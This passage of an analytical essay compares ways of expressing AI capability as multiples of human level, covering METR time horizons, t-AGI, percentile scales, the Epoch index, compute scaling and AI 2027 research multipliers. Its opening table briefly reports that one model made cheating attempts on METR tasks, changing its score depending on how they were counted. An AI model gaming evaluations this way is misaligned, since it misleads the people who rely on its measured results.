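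| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the cheating attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

One model's horizon can therefore vary 24-fold depending on the scoring rule. The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not call any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

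Cotra, who works at METR, says the estimates have become so noisy because the suite has few very long tasks, and their lengths are more often guessed than timed. The best models also complete nearly every task, so the suite barely distinguishes between them (a ceiling effect). METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

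METR has since tried to extend the range of its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the lengths of those longer tasks are again estimates. Timing people on a task that takes months would cost a great deal, and newer models would be out before they finished.

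### Sixteen hours and one hour

A system with a 16-hour horizon isn't necessarily 16 times as able as one with a one-hour horizon, nor does it necessarily do 16 times as much work. This would be true even if difficulty grew in proportion to time, which Lewis doubts.

A longer time horizon means that a system can handle longer chains of dependent steps, but it doesn't measure how much the system produces in a day. A system with a one-hour horizon can attempt 16 one-hour tasks, or 16,000, one after another or all at once. METR therefore doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. It wants tasks that are harder to split up, such as debugging a complex program where each repair reveals a new fault.

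As for ability, the gain depends on which tasks we look at. With β at 1, the curve gives these success rates:

| Length of task | One-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 94% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 50% |

The system with the longer horizon succeeds about as often as the other on one-minute tasks, 1.9 times as often on one-hour tasks, and 8.5 times as often on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 16 times as high at every task length because β is 1, and would be four times as high if β were 0.5.

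To express a system's horizon in H, we would also need to divide it by the reference human's horizon, which we don't have. METR sets the length of a task by how long it took the people who completed it and leaves out those who failed. A professional who can finish any task in the suite, given enough time, has no finite horizon on this scale.

METR's task times depend on who does the work. Its professionals come to each task with no background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Somebody who already knew the project would be faster. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, mentions an estimate that experts in the particular field could be up to ten times faster (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). A task that METR rates at 16 hours might then take such an expert as little as 1.6 hours.

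Naam also compares the benchmark with data that Google and OpenAI have published about work inside their own companies. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments, he calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's trend would predict horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, for the same systems.

Those two ratios are rough because the longer horizons are extrapolated, but their direction is credible. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only checking whether it passed automatic tests.

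Even within METR's suite, a horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was predicted to succeed half the time. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that takes cost into account, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its trial case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If agents can make the early improvements for less money but run out of ideas sooner, the horizon is the point where the two cost curves cross. A manager could use this measure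 to choose between people and agents for a given budget, but like the time horizon, it needs a separate value for every kind of work.

### Beating a group of experts

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale that covers most cognitive tasks. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts who have time t for each task (Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*). The time limit applies only to the experts. A one-second AGI would beat them at recognising objects or answering trivia questions, a one-hour AGI at exam papers and short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system.

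Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. He also expected the first system at any level to be far better than any human at much shorter tasks. For example, a system that can match experts over 100 hours would already be well beyond them at one-hour tasks.

A commenter objected that t doesn't count what experts learned beforehand. For example, the physicist Ed Witten could take one second to answer string theory questions that no AI of the time could answer at all, because he had thought about them for years. Ngo replied that it is unfair to choose questions to suit one expert's private knowledge, and that an AI could equally win if it chose the questions.

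The same commenter compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Both tasks take a month, but he expected language models to manage the summary soon and never the lidar design. Ngo agreed that AI won't master all one-month tasks at the same moment, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. If the commenter is right, t and METR's horizon are both poor measures of difficulty for AI.

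Ngo added a second number to describe systems above human level. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working on a task for a year.

Small versions of this test are possible. In Kasparov's game against the World, n was 50,000 and t was four months, and the World lost. The full version isn't possible, because everyone alive, including farmers, would have to stop their other work for a year, and nobody would be left to judge the result. Even if we managed to run it, we could do so only once, and a loss might only show that people were badly organised, since no organisation has ever coordinated eight billion people on a single task.

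We could extrapolate from smaller groups, but the answer depends on the parallel exponent λ. Ngo's superintelligence is eight billion H by headcount. If a group's output grows with the square root of its size (λ = 0.5), the whole species produces about 89,000 times as much as one person, and a system at 89,000H would match it. If λ is 0.3, the figure is about 935H, so a system at 1,000H, measured by output, would already be a superintelligence by Ngo's standard. Nobody knows which exponent would apply to eight billion people.

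### Percentiles and their ceiling

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre complains that the phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities it means. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses percentiles to specify which humans.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
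| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. A system that writes in English, for example, is compared with adults who are fluent and literate in English. In research mathematics, the median score would be zero if all adults were included. Morris and colleagues rate narrow systems separately from general ones. In 2023 they put Stockfish at the superhuman level for chess and ChatGPT at the emerging level as a general system.

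The scale works well for describing where a system stands among people, but it can't be extended past them, because a system's percentile can't rise once it is better than everyone. The first chess program to overtake every human is at the same level as the latest Stockfish, although Stockfish would beat it almost every time. If 1H is the best human, a 1.1H system and a 1,000H system would also share the top level. The steps below that level aren't equal either. In a profession of two million people, moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile means overtaking 800,000 of them, while the entire virtuoso level contains 20,000.

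### Uneven profiles

A single system's percentile and time horizon can vary greatly with the type of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows how uneven one system's abilities can be. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the reference and divide that person's cognition into ten abilities, worth ten points each. The abilities come from the classification that many psychologists use for human test results. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

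| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and still knowing it days later. A person with that profile could pass a university exam but wouldn't remember new colleagues the next day. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models would presumably score higher on several rows. The scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so the table can't show further improvement where a model already has ten points, and a score of 57 isn't really 0.57H.

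ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, has a similar ceiling. It measures how efficiently a system learns to play abstract puzzle games it has never seen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It used the "Provider Adapter" harness, the software that connected the model to the test. With the standard harness, which is the same for all developers, Astra scored 62.7%, so the change of harness accounted for about 37 percentage points.

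The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also counted actions. Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. If H multiplies efficiency, Astra is at about 2.07H, since it used 48.3% as many actions. The foundation cautions that a perfect score would not prove a system is an AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

Models of the same generation do much worse at tasks that depend on judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming,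 and is hard to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm.

OpenAI's figures on its own coding agents show the same unevenness within a single workplace. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but at only 29% of assignments to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that these rates also depend on what its staff choose to delegate, which may change as the agents improve. Researchers who come to trust an agent with easy work may start giving it harder work, which would lower its success rate.

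Comparisons with people also depend on how much time and money each side gets. PaperBench asks AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In the original study from April 2025, people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long (joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*). The unequal time limits may have been reasonable then, since agents stopped making progress after a few hours. Newer models could probably make better use of a larger budget, so the old two-to-one ratio may understate their ability even on the same papers.

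### How averaging decides the multiple

This example looks for a single H for OpenAI's systems of autumn 2026, treating Astra and the company's agents as one system. The table compares five of the results above with human performance. The first is Astra's efficiency at new games. The other four are the agents' success rates, compared with a reference researcher who is assumed to always succeed, which overstates the researcher's success rate.

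| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Learning new puzzle games | 2.07H |
| Monitoring training | 0.79H |
| Answering technical questions | 0.72H |
| Building training and test environments | 0.29H |
| Writing code to run models | 0.25H |

The system is at 0.82H by the arithmetic mean, 0.61H by the geometric mean, and 0.25H by its weakest result. The highest figure is about three times the lowest, which is tolerable for a rough estimate. But the list leaves out most of what the system can and can't do.

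We could reasonably add arithmetic, because an agent can run a calculator program. By Hall's figures, a desktop computer of 2007 was already at about ten trillion H at it. We could also add the design of evaluations. OpenAI's agents are at 0H there if they did no better than the models METR reported on and we count only useful designs.

| Tasks included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
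|---|---|---|---|
| The five above | 0.82H | 0.61H | 0.25H |
| With sums | 1.7 trillion H | 97H | 0.25H |
| With sums and evaluation design | 1.4 trillion H | 0H | 0H |

All nine values describe one system and come from the same measurements. The largest number on the list dominates the arithmetic mean, so including a task that computers have done well for decades can make the mean enormous. The geometric mean is less extreme, but a single score of zero makes it zero. GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* have an arithmetic mean of 0.57, but their geometric mean and minimum are both zero.

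The right choice depends on what the number is for. Someone who wants to replace a researcher altogether should look at the minimum, because the job includes the tasks that the system can't do. A manager who can give the agents some tasks and people the rest will decide from the separate rows and doesn't need an average.

### Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark scores without averaging them. Epoch AI assumes that every model has one level of capability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

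1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A computer fits C, D and a to all the known scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. This matters because models from 2023 score near zero on today's hardest benchmarks, while today's models score near the maximum on the hardest benchmarks of 2023.

The ECI formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, so ECI scores also have no true zero, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but it could equally have chosen 30 and 50.

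Differences in ECI scores can be used to estimate differences in time horizon. According to Naam, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five ECI points among the models that METR tested. By that rule, two models that are 20 points apart differ 16-fold in horizon. OpenAI calculates that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, while Epoch AI's figure is 14 a year since late 2024. By the same rule, horizons grow about tenfold and sevenfold a year at these rates, respectively. The rule has all the problems of the time horizon, including the gap between test tasks and messy ones, and it is based on models below the level where METR's measurements become unreliable.

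The index also rates only models. Without a score for people, 1H has no place on it.

### Standard deviations per tenfold compute

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) that each tenfold increase in "effective compute" improves a system by about one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a new training method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase.

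The estimate comes mostly from exams. Greenblatt converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentiles among human test-takers into standard deviations and took the difference. GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a test for American university applicants, by 1.2 on the law school admission test, and by 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam for secondary school pupils. He also found gains of about one standard deviation between successive OpenAI models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) on competitive programming and on a mathematics competition, and he thinks each model had roughly ten times the effective compute of the one before.

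Other evidence suggests larger gains. People whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A brain ten times larger would be 20 of these steps up, which would add six standard deviations of IQ. This extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes, and Greenblatt gives it less weight than the exams. From the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, he gets two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase. His preferred estimate is about 1.2, with what he calls huge error bars.

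At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, a thousandfold increase is worth 3.6 standard deviations. That would move a system from the median of a profession with two million members to about 320th place. Greenblatt assumes that the same increase would also allow 27 times as many copies, each running about twice as fast. Each copy would still be within the human range, even though the system had 1,000 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

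Standard deviations can extend the scale past the point where percentiles stop. Greenblatt describes the best person in a field of two million as about five standard deviations above the median. We would have to search 400,000 Earths to find someone at seven. But this extends the normal curve far beyond anyone who has been tested, and he expects human variation to run out at seven to nine standard deviations. He also suspects that his model makes AI progress near the top of the human range look faster than it has been.

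The amount of useful work that a standard deviation adds also varies by field. In some fields, a mind six standard deviations above the best human might do little better than that human, because little is left to gain. Greenblatt thinks AI research is different, at least up to the top of the human range. The best scientists at an AI company seem to get far more out of the same computers than the median scientist.

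## The multiples assigned to automated AI research

Forecasters have published multiples for AI research and explained their reasoning. The most detailed set is in AI 2027 (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by December 2027.

These multiples measure progress, not intelligence. The "AI R&D progress multiplier" is the number of weeks the company would need without AI help to match the progress it makes in one week with it. It covers only algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability out of the same computation, so gains from extra chips don't count. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assigns a multiplier to each of four milestones.

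| Milestone | What the system can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all of AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 |
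| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional by twice that gap at every cognitive task, with the gap taken across the whole field | 2,000 |

In the scenario, about half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from more computation. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is therefore only about five times as fast. By the same reasoning, superintelligence would make overall progress about 1,000 times as fast.

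Like H, the multiplier depends on a reference group. If a company dismissed the researchers whom AI had made redundant, its progress without AI would slow down and its multiplier would rise, even though the AI had not changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by always comparing with the staff they project for OpenBrain. They have no similar fix for discoveries that people would never make without AI, for which the multiplier is infinite. The scenario's multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest reading that as a loose average of fields where it is 1,000 and fields where it is infinite. A true average that included infinite values would itself be infinite, so the figure of 1,000,000 can't be taken literally.

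### From 900 times the labour to 25 times the progress

A superhuman AI researcher gives the company 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain step by step why they expect only 25 times the progress.

They start by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. The company still has the same chips, so each hour of work comes with a thirtieth of the computing power. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose research uses more computation. Extending it to a thirtieth, they put the pace at 22%, and 22% of 30 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8, but the error is small beside the other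 uncertainties.)

Next they add 30 times as many workers, which they guess would triple progress, implying a parallel exponent λ of about 0.32. The extra workers can check experiments for bugs and stop failing ones early, but can't supply more chips. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies progress by another 2.5, for a total of a little over 50. Finally, they roughly halve the total, to 26, because copies of one system share blind spots, though their guess at this loss has a wide range.

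A survey seems to offer some support for the result. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. They expected overall progress to be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, and about 5 times on average. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average to convert it to algorithmic progress and multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the workers, which gave 24. They were surprised that the two answers agreed so closely, but both calculations use the same 2.5. Only the first includes a penalty for shared blind spots, which would reduce the survey's figure to about 12.

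They also tried listing every way such a system could help and multiplying the separate speed-ups, but they rejected the result, 417, because it felt too high. The same method had given 5.8 for the superhuman coder, and they based their multiplier of 5 on that figure. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to suspect that 5 is too high as well.

Critics object that Amdahl's law rules out even these multipliers, since a task that takes 10% of researchers' time and can't be sped up would limit research to ten times its usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a system could also choose better experiments. If the company learned ten times as much from each experiment, progress would be ten times as fast, even with experiments taking as long as before. The reply is sound, but it makes the forecast depend on how much better than a person a system can be at choosing experiments.

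In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum exchange about the scenario, one participant adds that each milestone already refers to the weakest skill that could slow research down. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat the best people even at that skill, so many of its other skills would be well beyond theirs, as Grace argued.

### The gap between median and best researchers

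Kokotajlo and Lifland describe systems above the best human in terms of the gap between the median and the best human. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. For "research taste" alone, meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, the median answer was 3.25 times.

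A superintelligent AI researcher is two of these gaps above the best human. Each gap is a ratio of 3.25, so the system's research taste is worth 3.25 × 3.25, or about 11 times the best researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore raise the multiplier tenfold, from 25 to 250. If the best researcher is 1H, such a system is at 11H. This multiple has a clear meaning because it refers to how much faster research goes.

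The size of the gap depends on whom we compare, though, and squaring it magnifies the differences:

| How the gap is measured | Best compared with median | Two gaps above the best |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste within a company | 3.25 times | 11H |
| Overall, as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed before their survey | 4 times | 16H |
| Overall, as the eight researchers estimated | 6.25 times | 39H |
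| Research taste across the field, low estimate | 9.75 times | 95H |
| Research taste across the field, high estimate | 32.5 times | 1,056H |

The last two rows use Kokotajlo and Lifland's remark that the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Both rows also depend on the assumption that the field's best researcher works at such a company. Since superintelligence is defined by the gap across a whole field, a superintelligence could be anywhere from about 100H to 1,000H at AI research.

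In the forecast, the gap in AI research between the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence is slightly smaller than the previous jump. That fits the low estimate, which requires a ninefold improvement, but the high estimate requires a hundredfold improvement, or about two jumps.

A company could raise the milestone by hiring more researchers. If ability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the forecast assumes, the best of 1,000 researchers is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. A ratio of 3.25 between the best and median researchers at the smaller company would become about 4.1 at the larger one. A superintelligent researcher would then have to be 16 times as good as the larger company's best human, who would also be better than the smaller company's best, instead of 11 times.

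Nobody has observed researchers or systems in this range, so the forecast needs a reason to expect ability to extend that far. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of diminishing returns among the best researchers. They also argue by analogy that the unknown part of a distribution is probably about as long as the known part, just as a pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for days will probably last for days more. They call this highly speculative.

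The gap also determines the forecast's dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that by the time AI matches the median company researcher, the world will have done the equivalent of ten years of research at its 2025 pace. People alone would then need five more years to get AI to the level of the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. Crossing two more gaps multiplies the total by 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, so people alone would need another 19. With a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250 along the way, those 19 years shrink to about four months.

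If the first gap took ten years instead of five, the next two would take people 60 years instead of 19. The forecast's 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years of human work for this step, and from 2.4 to a million years for the final step to superintelligence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

### 1.6 million person-years in a month

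In October 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 330,000 copies of its best system, Agent-4, at 57 times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as 18.8 million people, so in one month they do about 1.6 million person-years of research. A team of 100 people would need almost 16,000 years to do the same amount.

This figure depends on how we count. The scenario sets human thinking at 10 words a second. Davidson's rate is close to that, but Aschenbrenner's is at most a sixth of it, which would give at least six times as many person-years. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat 200,000 copies of a superhuman researcher as 50,000 agents, since one agent may use several copies at once. That ratio would reduce the month's work to about 400,000 person-years.

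Whichever count we use, progress speeds up far less than the amount of thinking increases. In September, when 300,000 copies run at 50 times human speed, the progress multiplier is about 50. OpenBrain is projected in the forecast to have roughly 1,700 human researchers, so it gets about 50 times the progress from about 9,000 times the labour.

The scenario attributes this to a shortage of computing power for experiments. Figures from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* show how severe the shortage would be. In 2024, OpenAI had about 1,000 employees and the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips running experiments, or ten chips per person. In the third quarter of 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s running experiments for 15 million human equivalents. Each hour of thinking then has about a 45th of the computing power for experiments that it had in 2024. OpenBrain uses only 6% of its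 computing power to run AI researchers, because additional researchers would have too few experiments to work on.

Agent-4 gets very different multiples depending on what we measure:

| What is measured | Agent-4 in September 2027 |
|---|---|
| Hours of thinking, all copies together | 15 million H |
| Human team it can replace for a month | 200 top experts |
| Algorithmic progress | 50 times the pace without AI |
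| Efficiency at learning new skills | 1/4,000H |

The last figure reflects the scenario's assumption that Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same skills. AI 2027 defines replacing the 200 experts as completing 95% of their tasks more cheaply or faster. This makes Agent-4 roughly a (1 month, 200)-AGI in Ngo's notation, even though its copies do as much thinking as 15 million people.

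### Thirty person-years or a million

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked why superintelligence should take so much work in the scenario. The reply was that the amount depends on how badly researchers work in parallel. The 330,000 copies are 3,300 times as many as a team of 100, but they might get only 50 times as much done. In that case, the copies would do in a month what 100 people would do in about 240 years, or 24,000 person-years of work. The implied λ is 0.48. The copies would also have only a month's worth of computing power for experiments, however many years of thinking they did.

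Byrnes's own estimate is far lower. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain does, will. He expects that once such a system does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Ignoring losses from working in parallel, a 1,000H workforce would finish 30 person-years of research in 11 days, but would need 1,600 years to finish 1.6 million person-years.

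His main evidence is the human brain. Its design is simple enough to fit in our genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet with that same design, humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets. An AI with an equally general method of learning would not need separate research to become good at industrial design or robotics. It would learn them itself, as a person learns to operate an unfamiliar robot within a few hours.

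*Foom & Doom 1* argues that such a method could exist even though no one has found it yet, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. People put wheels on suitcases much later than they could have, and many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover.

The scenario's reply is that the leading AI companies already do hundreds or perhaps a few thousand person-years of relevant research a year, and that the gap between the first important AI and superintelligence seems larger than a year of current progress. After allowing for diminishing returns and scarce computing power, the reply estimates that closing the gap would take at least thousands of person-years, and probably many more.

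Part of the disagreement is about where to start counting. Byrnes starts once researchers have a working example of the right method, and leaves out the decades they may spend looking for it. The paper starts from systems that are already useful and improve mostly by trial and error. The brain supports the claim that a simple, general design is possible, but it is little evidence of how quickly engineers could turn a crude first version into a good one. Both the 30 person-years and the paper's figure of thousands are guesses.

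### Later forecasts

AI Futures Project has since become more cautious about the scenario's early multipliers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original model in December, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. A significant reason is that the group now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding.

Other forecasters are more doubtful. METR (2025) reported a study that asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely effective compute was to start growing three times as fast. The median probability was only 20.5% among the experts and 18% among the superforecasters, even assuming that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder would already make overall progress about three times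 as fast, because algorithmic progress would be five times as fast while computing power grew at its usual rate, and the average of five and one is three.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

A large multiplier doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose AI makes research 25 times as fast, but each improvement to the AI barely makes it a better researcher. Progress would be rapid at first, then slow down as new ideas become harder to find.

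Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when acceleration would continue without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their basic model, the condition is

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the pace of new improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient, apart from any help from AI. b is the percentage change in that pace when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms. If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, then a + bc is 0.8, so growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

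The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the monthly improvement also exactly doubles, the percentage growth rate stays the same. The rate rises only if the monthly improvement more than doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the condition. Based on reported productivity gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Research productivity doubles every five points at 15% and every eight points at 9%. Feedback therefore seems too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

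They describe the estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also depends on how well engineers' gains represent gains in research as a whole, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for results.

The return to research effort is another large uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the model used earlier for computer chips, this ratio is λ/β, so we can test the condition without knowing λ and β separately.

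Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a leading one. If research effort triples every year, which is in line with their figures for staff and chips, the return is about 0.4 at the lowest estimate and 2.1 at the highest. If each 1% improvement in algorithms raised research effort by 1%, progress would slow down with the lower return and accelerate with the higher.

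It is also unclear how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, broadly defined as training that didn't directly produce a released model. AI 2027 assumed that research experiments took only 4% of all OpenAI's computing power that year. The two figures use different definitions, but if the broader definition is the better guide to what research needs, a sudden increase in AI researchers would leave each of them even shorter of computing power than AI 2027 assumes. No public data show how much computing power companies spend on running AI researchers.

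An acceleration might also stop early because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. Even if AI made one free, training would still cost half as much as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other process too.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code. AI might then become far better at improving its own algorithms but improve more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or hard-to-check judgements. In that case, a multiplier of 2,000 for AI research would not apply to medicine or engineering.

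## What level cures, new science and nanotechnology are said to need

Forecasters outside AI research rarely state the level of intelligence they have in mind as a multiple of a human's. Instead, they describe a workforce, a speed or a type of mind.

The best-known description is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He expects "powerful AI" to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) claim more broadly that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and they calculate how much research effort this would take.

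In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) investigated whether tiny self-copying machines are feasible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the Takeoff Forecast, replied with his own estimates. Two other claims in the table come from forum comments, one about ageing and one about nanotechnology.

| Capability | Level claimed | Reading of H | Argument offered |
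|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | "Millions" of copies, each "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", at "10x-100x human speed" | Copies, speed and quality; no multiple given for quality | A few discoveries drive most progress, and more talent would bring them sooner |
| A century of technology in a decade (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Research effort up "by a factor of 600 or more", or 10,000 to allow for physical limits | Human equivalents | A model of how research effort becomes progress |
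| Curing ageing (forum comment) | An IQ of 1,000,000, as a metaphor; 300 would probably not be enough | Quality; no multiple given | Clever people already work on ageing and are still near the beginning |
| A self-copying nanofactory (Kokotajlo) | "A million superintelligences" for a few years, with about a 50% chance | Copies; no multiple given for quality | They could do far more research than humanity has done |
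| The same, almost without experiments (forum comment) | 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years, with perhaps a 40% chance | Hours of thought | Enough intelligence can often achieve what physics allows |
| Diamond-like nanomachines (Yudkowsky) | No multiple given | Quality | Such machines could be far stronger than living cells |

None of these writers calls for a 1,000H system. Amodei's figures for copies and speed give a usable number, since a million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. But "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is only a ranking and doesn't measure how much smarter the system would be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later compared it to 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, again without saying how much more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that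 he expected such a system within a year or two.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

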